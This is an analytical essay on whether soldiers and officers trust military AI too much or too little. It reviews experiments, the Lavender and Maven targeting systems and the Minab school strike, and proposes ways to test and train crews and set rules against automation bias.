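The totals suggest that the study counted some rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed as rejections of the AI's advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516, so it must include the rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. The advice was correct in about 258 of them, and the study records 229 rejections of it, which would mean that the cadets refused correct advice almost nine times in ten. But if their first answers were right as often as during practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those rounds,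 which leaves only about 30 real rejections.

Even these findings may not show distrust of AI, because the researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes a similar pattern in how people responded to AI recommendations for user-interface settings, where no lives were at stake. People who considered themselves experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms, while self-described non-experts were readier to accept the AI's recommendations, at least when it presented them differently each time.

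Calling this aversion is also a problem because the AI was right only half the time about a choice between two answers, which is no better than chance. The participants couldn't have known this, but ignoring the AI completely would have left them no worse off on average. The figure for wrong advice is therefore much more informative than the 45 per cent.

### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

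The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was wider when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

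This directly challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends. However, comparing two sources does not show whether people approve too many strikes. Suppose 60 of every 100 recommended targets are legitimate, and participants approve 80 when a human recommends them and 70 when the AI does. They clearly prefer the human, but they still approve at least ten illegitimate strikes on the AI's advice. Preferring human officers is also not aversion to AI if the officers have better information. Judging whether people trust AI too much or too little therefore requires knowing how accurate both sources are.

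The effect of collateral damage could also arise because participants want stronger evidence when a mistake would kill more people, even if their opinion of the AI stays the same. Suppose they believe that human officers are right 90 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent. They want to be 70 per cent sure before a strike that endangers few civilians, and 85 per cent sure before one that endangers many. They will approve the first strike whichever source recommends it, but the second only if a human does.

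According to the study's abstract, reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion to the AI's advice and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of it. A reader commented below the abstract that the second experiment displayed three pieces of source data with each strike. Such details helped only if people approved more of the good strikes without also approving more of the bad ones. A smaller gap between human and machine doesn't by itself show that they did.

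Another reader wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching them. That is plausible, since critics accuse the Israeli military of relying on a computer's advice to approve deadly strikes. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). In this conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine imaginary systems with randomly combined features. Comparing the average ratings for systems with and without a feature shows how much that feature affects the ratings. Officers used a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

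| Feature of the imaginary system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Shares control with a human | 0.68 |
| Used for protection | 0.66 |
| Used for intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0.47 |

The officers favoured accurate systems under some human control and distrusted those that killed many civilians. Both American and international regulation also raised their trust. These responses are sensible, and Lushenko takes them as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

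But people may not apply the sensible standards they describe. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit rated their computer aid below its true accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Lushenko's officers also read how precise each system was, whereas officers in the field often have to judge this for themselves. The article is about strategic decisions, but its scenario describes a new technology in a large war, so the ratings may reflect officers' views of weapons and equipment more than their views of advice on whether to fight.

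### Australian trainees behind a gun camera

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and others put 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in the role of a gunner covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each. In one set, a stranger came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a stranger walked past holding a gun or a phone. The trainees could click the mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

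Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had none. The labels could be right or wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

The task was hard enough that accurate labels could have helped. Read as an ordinary logit model, a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, the results for the sharper footage of the cabin imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera. On this reading, the trainees shot most of the people with cameras, and a correct label apparently did little to stop them.

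Still, the participants had good reason to ignore the labels. The briefing had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and half the labels across the full set of clips were. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people also prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar tool. With only 81 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and the researchers caution against concluding that such labels will have no effect in battle.

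### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines do, because they measured different things.

| Study | What people could check | What happened if they ignored the AI | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin | The aircraft, against a guide | Their first answer stood | Changes of answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Little at first, more with explanations | No strike | Approval of AI and human recommendations |
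| Lushenko | Nothing, because the scenario supplied the facts | Nothing | Stated trust |
| Dobos and colleagues | The person on the video | They relied on their own eyes | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |

People relied on the AI least when they could look at the evidence themselves. The Australians could watch the video, and the cadets' errors come from rounds in which the aircraft's features were visible. This agrees with the older finding that people check more when checking is easy. Checking is much harder for a crew with a radio detector, because people can't see or hear radio signals.

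The consequences of rejecting the AI's advice also differed. An Israeli participant who doubted the system could refuse the strike, and refusing had no obvious victim in the experiment. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin note in their review of earlier research that people generally judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. That makes refusal attractive when the AI recommends killing someone. Participants in the aircraft task didn't have this option, because they had to choose either "friendly" or "enemy".

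The studies tested how people respond to a new adviser over a short session. None followed people through weeks of using a system that was nearly always right, when complacency would be most likely to set in. People who relied little on the adviser in these sessions could still come to rely on it heavily after a few uneventful months.

### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

Reports from Gaza about the targeting software Lavender seem to contradict the Israeli experiment. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that the military used an AI-driven list to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input, despite a 10 per cent false-positive rate. *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets and that many operators approved its suggestions in as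 little as 20 seconds.

The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to kill. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says military lawyers have to sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin think early reports that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

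A legal review doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the identification, because a lawyer might examine the expected civilian casualties but assume the target is a militant. The rules on casualties had also loosened. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military said the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level target, the NZ Herald reports. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, drawing on soldiers' testimony, says the ratio in the recent war was about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member.

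Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it doesn't show on its own how much anyone trusted Lavender. The analysts may have believed that it was almost never wrong, which would be over-confidence. They may have had doubts but no time to act on them. Or commanders may have known that about one target in ten was a mistake and decided to go ahead anyway. In that case they knowingly accepted the deaths, and more accurate information about the software's error rate would not have changed their decision.

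Reviewing 37,000 names for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in 16 days, so the number of targets alone did not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. If reviews were much shorter than ten minutes, someone had decided how many analysts to assign and how fast they should work, and those decisions matter more than the analysts' psychology.

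Speed also explains how soldiers can be wary of individual recommendations while AI increases the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the human targets and only 40 per cent of the AI's. They would approve 80 strikes a year from the analysts' targets and 7,300 from the AI's. The experiment measured the approval rate, but much of the alarm about Gaza concerns the total number of strikes.

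Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". If so, the approvals served partly to make the bombing look lawful, and training analysts to be more sceptical would not address that. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it.

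### A Chinese ship and hidden AI advice

CNN reported the same month that false intelligence produced with the help of AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, which could have caused a serious confrontation. The case shows that wrong AI output can get a long way through a military organisation.

The experiments also leave a gap, because they told participants when advice came from an AI. In a real headquarters, an officer may receive an intelligence report without knowing that software wrote or filtered part of it. One reader of Schneier's blog, who describes having worked with intelligence analysts, raises this objection to the Israeli study, saying that analysts can no longer trace information back along the chain to tell which parts came from AI or what the software left out. An officer who is wary of AI would then have no reason to be wary of the report. Labelling AI-assisted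 intelligence would give that officer a reason to ask for confirmation from another source.

### Do these findings apply to systems that protect the user?

An officer who is generally sceptical of AI would probably approve fewer strikes. For the vehicle crew with the drone detector, the same scepticism could make them either safer or less safe, depending on whether the detector is sounding an alarm. A sceptical crew might dismiss more real alarms, but might also keep a better lookout when the tablet shows nothing.

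In the strike experiments, the AI also made a recommendation, which participants could examine. None of these studies tested what people do when a system gives no warning, which is when gaps in a detector's coverage matter most. Reluctance to cause harm by acting doesn't protect soldiers in that situation either, because a crew that leaves its nets in the truck may not feel that it has made a decision.

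The Australian study comes closest, because the gunners were protecting people. But those people were colleagues facing a threat the gunners could see, and the gunners themselves were in an imaginary shelter 500 metres away. They had no chance to give up a precaution if the software made them feel safe.

The officers in Lushenko's study trusted AI slightly more for protection than for strikes. The difference was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a fifth of a step on the original five-point scale, and the evidence for it was weak. Their trust also rose with the number of soldiers a system saved, but the scenario included that number, whereas soldiers with a new jammer have to estimate it.

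The experiments make it less plausible that military personnel simply obey computers, but provide almost no evidence about whether soldiers drop other defences when given a protective system. To find out, researchers would have to give soldiers a system with known gaps and observe which precautions they stop taking.

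## How can over-reliance be found and reduced before combat?

An army can run that experiment itself before it sends a new protective system to war. It can give crews the equipment, have them patrol as usual, make the equipment fail without warning, and record what the crews do. Testers have often concentrated on the machine rather than the crew. When the US Army tested revised Patriot software after the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley found that the testers treated the operators' effect on performance as secondary and thought questionnaires would mostly cover it. But people who are new to a system don't know what they are missing, so they can't report it on a questionnaire.

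### Testing the crew and the system together

Testers first need a claim about what the kit covers that is specific enough to be proved false. "Drone protection" is too vague. For the vehicle crew's kit, the claim might be: "In open country, with its data link working, the detector picks up the radio-controlled drones in its library at one kilometre or more. It does not pick up drones on a fibre-optic cable." Before the exercise, each soldier writes down what they think the kit covers, so that testers can compare the soldiers' beliefs with their behaviour.

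The crews then go on a long patrol, with a route to follow and a radio to answer. Nothing happens for most of it, but occasionally the testers fly an unarmed drone. Sometimes they also feed the tablet a wrong label, freeze the data link or use a drone on a cable. Some of these events should come at busy moments, since the night crew at Tower 22 were watching a friendly drone land when the attack came. The crews know that the kit can fail, as they would in war, but not when or how. Other crews do the same patrol with a hand-operated jammer and no detector, so that testers can tell whether a crew missed a drone because of the kit or because drones are hard to spot.

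Crews become suspicious of a system after they first see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with software that reported and diagnosed faults. Among students who had never seen the software fail, 80 per cent overlooked the first fault it didn't report, but only 22 per cent overlooked the second. Testers who put ten failures into one patrol will therefore mostly measure crews that are already suspicious. They will learn more from many crews that each meet a few failures.

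In the following invented results, 40 crews have the detector and 40 do not. Each crew meets each event once, in varying order.

| Event | Right response | Crews with the detector that respond correctly | Crews without it that respond correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile radio-controlled drone, correct alert | Jam it or take cover | 37 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Friendly drone, wrongly labelled hostile | Leave the jammer off | 24 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
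| Hostile radio-controlled drone, no alert because the link has frozen | Jam it or take cover | 14 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Hostile drone on a cable, no alert | Take cover | 10 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

The detector helps a great deal when it is right, but crews that have it notice fewer than half as many cable-guided drones as crews without it. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how many of the enemy's drones are on cables. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones. If 15 of every 100 hostile drones are on cables, crews with the detector respond correctly to about 80 of the 100, and crews without it to 55. If 70 of every 100 are on cables, crews with the detector respond correctly to only about 44, so they would be better off without it.

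A single score would hide this, because it depends on how many events of each kind the testers chose to stage. The failures in each row also need different remedies. The wrong label calls for a quick way to ask whose drone it is, the frozen link for a display that shows when the link has frozen, and the cable-guided drone for a lookout and nets. An experiment like the one with the West Point cadets, who resisted wrong advice fairly well, would fill in only the second row.

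Testers should also record what crews do before any drone appears. If 33 of the 40 crews without the detector hang nets when they stop, but only 15 of the crews with it do, the detector has led many crews to give up a precaution. That matters even if no drone finds them during the exercise.

None of this works if the crews are unready. Hawley uses the US Government Accountability Office's term "hollow test" for a test from which nobody learns anything about the system. In the Patriot software test, the testers scripted much of the test to work around the weaknesses of poorly prepared crews. A good result from such a test could be due to the script.

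### How many clean trials are enough?

Testers can cause failures in order to watch the crew, but they also need to know how often the system fails by itself. If it fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

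The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers who see one need about 475 trials in total to support the 1 per cent claim.

The trials also have to be independent. Flying the same drone over the same field 300 times in an afternoon is closer to repeating one trial than to running 300. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If testers divide 300 clean trials equally between fields, towns, woods and hills, they have 75 in each, and the bound for towns alone is 4 per cent.

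Averages can hide large differences of this kind. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old and the software has since changed, but a commander who knew only the average would have trusted the system far too much in such conditions.

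Testers can get around part of the problem by causing failures on purpose, which lets them estimate the system's error rate separately from the share of errors crews miss. Estimating a low error rate takes hundreds or thousands of trials, but engineers can run many of them without a crew by replaying recorded signals. Estimating the share crews miss takes only a few dozen crews, because testers don't have to wait for the system to go wrong. However, testers can only cause failures they have thought of.

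### When test results expire

A record of 300 clean trials applies only to the software version tested. If the manufacturer updates the software every month and the army manages 50 trials a month, the trials of any one version cannot bring the bound below 6 per cent. Testers can count older trials if they have good reason to think that the update did not change the relevant functions. Replaying recorded signals through the new version helps to check this, but the recordings contain only old threats.

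An update can also change what the crew has to do. According to Hawley, the army's evaluators concluded that the revised Patriot software required more of its operators than the army's training standard prepared them for. In a civilian example from Kahn and colleagues, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update that changed how the driver-assistance system alerts drivers. Drivers received a written summary they could skip, and no training. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand, with requalification where the technology requires it.

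New enemy tactics are harder to allow for, because the 3/n bound treats failures as chance events. Suppose a detector always misses drones on one unusual flight path, which one drone in 200 takes. There is a 22 per cent chance that 300 random trials will never include that path. An enemy who discovers the path can use it every time, raising the failure rate from half a per cent to 100 per cent. As well as random trials, testing therefore needs a team that tries to beat the system and has access to the enemy's latest equipment. The coverage claim should also have an expiry date, and lapse early if the software changes or the enemy fields a new weapon.

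### Training people on failures

Warnings alone are a weak remedy for over-reliance. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the software could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the software also failed to report two of ten faults during training. Only 18 per cent of these students overlooked the first unreported fault in the later test, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been warned. They also looked up more information while the software was reporting no faults, about 19 readings a minute instead of 14.

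Seeing the software miss faults in training did not help students catch wrong advice. When it later misdiagnosed a fault, 74 per cent of the students accepted the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look around more when the software was silent. With only about a dozen students in each group, the size of these effects is uncertain, but together the experiments suggest that practice with one kind of error doesn't help with the other. A vehicle crew that has practised catching wrong labels may be no better at noticing a drone the tablet doesn't show, so it needs to practise both.

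A larger experiment confirms that people learn from wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a similar simulation with 88 students. The software gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had previously seen only correct ones. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

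Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the evidence and five had opened all of it. Four of those five apparently hadn't taken in what they saw. Requiring soldiers to open the camera image before jamming would not help someone who looks at it without taking it in, but requiring them to say aloud what it shows might.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is consistent with the experiments, in which exposure to failures made errors less common but did not eliminate them. The experiments lasted only hours, so they can't show whether a soldier who sees a detector fail will still be checking it six months later. Armies should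 probably repeat the exposure regularly and keep other safeguards in place.

Too many staged failures could lead crews to think the detector is useless. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling crews afterwards which failures were staged and how often the detector fails in normal use.

### Expertise and the skills to keep

Hawley wanted more than exposure to failures. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended replacing the Patriot crews' drills with training on confusing scenarios that included "unbriefed surprises". A drill teaches the vehicle crew the sequence of alert, jam and report, but expertise also includes knowing why the detector might be silent when the crew hears buzzing overhead, and what to do about it.

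Hawley's argument is plausible, but no experiment compared deeper training with drills. Deeper training is also expensive. In 2006, the army's test command saw no sign that units could spare the time, resources or people to train adequately on the army's digital command systems. An army that buys a complicated system expecting expert crews to operate it needs to budget for training them to that level.

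Training time also limits how many skills soldiers can maintain without machines. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, urges the US Army to draw a "competence line" between tasks it hands to machines, tasks that people and machines share, and skills that soldiers must keep without assistance. Commanders would train and assess soldiers by these categories. Reid regards AI as central to acting faster than the enemy, but wants soldiers who can still fight when it is wrong or unavailable.

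One way to decide which skills to keep practising is to ask how soon after a failure soldiers would need them. The vehicle crew would need to hear a drone, spot it and take cover within seconds, with no time to relearn how. Working out a transmitter's position by hand is less urgent, so they can probably let that skill lapse. Switching off the detector for a day during an exercise would show which skills soldiers have already lost. But practising without the machine takes time away from other things, and in some tasks, like the catapult launch of an F/A-18, people do best to keep their hands off the controls.

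### Cross-checks and the Minab school strike

A second opinion is useful only if it draws on different information. On 28 February 2026, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, many of them children, and a preliminary assessment that the United States was at fault. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility.

The school building had once been part of a military base. Just Security reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed its civilian use by the time of the strike. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as military, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used those data to create the target coordinates without checking that the data were current. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*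 points out that human reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Adding reviewers with the same data would probably not have helped, but a reviewer who compared old and new satellite images might have stopped the strike.

The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, so this is not clearly a case of trusting AI too much. But the US military used the data very quickly. Its main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, combines many data feeds and had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Semafor reports that it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. That leaves less time for someone to notice an error by chance, so checks have to be deliberate.

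Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike. Human commanders still decide whether to strike.

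These changes address the right weakness, because public information and fresh reviews can contradict the database. But Maven can't correct the military's master databases by itself, so the same wrong entry can appear on the next target list unless a person fixes it.

Reviewers could also come to rely too much on the flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are out of date, and reviewers working without flags catch 6 and miss 14. If the software flags 15 of the 20 and reviewers stop examining unflagged targets, they miss 5. If it flags only 5, they miss 15, one more than without flags. The summary gives no error rates from before and after the changes. The military could test the changes by planting outdated targets in an exercise, some that the software flags and some that it doesn't, and counting how many of each kind reviewers catch.

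### Degraded sensors and near misses

Gettysburg's crew kept treating "unknown" contacts as if IFF worked, although it had been failing for weeks. A rule written in advance could have set the response to a certain number of faults in an hour. For instance, the watch would tell every ship in the group, put a warning on the display, and require a second source, such as the flying plan or a radio call, before firing at an unknown contact. For the vehicle crew, the rule could be that a lookout goes up whenever the data link drops. With such rules in place, a tired crew doesn't have to argue about whether the fault is serious.

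An enemy who knows that this rule makes a ship hold fire during IFF faults has a reason to cause them. The rule therefore needs an exception for contacts that are clearly attacking, and commanders should keep its thresholds secret.

Reports of near misses can reveal a problem before it kills anyone. If crews catch four of every five wrong labels, there are four harmless errors for each harmful one, and any of them could have been a warning. But crews are unlikely to report errors if they are punished for it, and the reports must reach someone who can act on them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators of the Minab strike found a failure at this last step. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen, and the systems involved did not share data.

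Hawley found a similar gap after the Patriot software test. If a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme's managers must present a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors their progress. If it reveals poor training, the evaluator can inform the responsible commands but can't make them respond. Problems with over-reliance usually involve training, so they are the most likely to go uncorrected.

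### What official rules require

The most detailed American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department rewrote in January 2023. That version requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also calls for training, realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and further testing after the system changes.

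The directive binds the US military, but it is an internal order rather than a law, and the department that enforces it can also revise it. Senior officials have to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the 2023 version exempts human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Many of the systems that protect soldiers are therefore exempt from the extra review, though they still need testing. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't cover a simple drone detector, although a crew can rely on one just as dangerously.

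The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The states that endorse it say they should train people to understand what military AI systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias, and should test the systems throughout their working lives. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and no inspector checks whether they comply. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has also included automation bias in its draft text, which isn't binding either.

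Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the closest binding duty in international law. It requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but doesn't mention interfaces or training. Each state conducts its own reviews, and the United States is not a party to the Protocol. None of these documents requires the test in the table or limits how often a crew may follow wrong advice or overlook a threat when the system gives no alert.

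Oversight after a disaster is also weak. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Congress created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply cut it back before the Minab strike, according to Michigan Public.

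### Do slower systems cost lives too?

Checks take time that an enemy can use. Reid argues that soldiers must sense, decide and strike faster than their opponents. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports on a policy memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg that also aims to speed up decisions with AI. If a crew waits for confirmation while a missile approaches, the people it is protecting may die.

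Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the threat. Suppose an air-defence system labels 100 contacts as hostile, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. A check that catches half of the wrong labels saves five aircraft. If the delay lets 2 per cent of the missiles through, the check causes about two extra hits and is worthwhile unless a hit is much worse than losing an aircraft. If the missiles are so fast that the delay lets 20 per cent through, it causes 18 extra hits and is worthwhile only if losing an aircraft is at least 3.6 times as bad as a hit.

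The objection is therefore strong when the target is a ballistic missile but weak when it is a building. The Minab school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and spending another hour on fresh satellite pictures would probably have done the military very little harm. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former American official Steven Feldstein adds that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month without a conclusive result. This is a good reply to people who want more strikes for their own sake, but it doesn't help a crew that has ten seconds to stop a missile.

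Most of the safeguards in this section don't use up those ten seconds, because crews test, train and agree on rules beforehand. More thorough checking need not take noticeably longer either. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had experienced an early failure looked at slightly more of the relevant evidence, 97 per cent instead of 92, without taking significantly more time.

Testing can also harm soldiers, however, if it delays equipment that would already help them. Suppose a unit suffers ten successful drone attacks a month, and a new jammer would stop four of them. During a three-month test, the unit would suffer 12 successful attacks that the jammer would have prevented. In a war, it is often better to issue the jammer immediately, tell crews plainly what it doesn't stop, order them to keep the nets up, and test it with them in the meantime. But if crews ignore the order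 and take the nets down as soon as the jammer arrives, issuing it early could lead to more deaths than the delay would.
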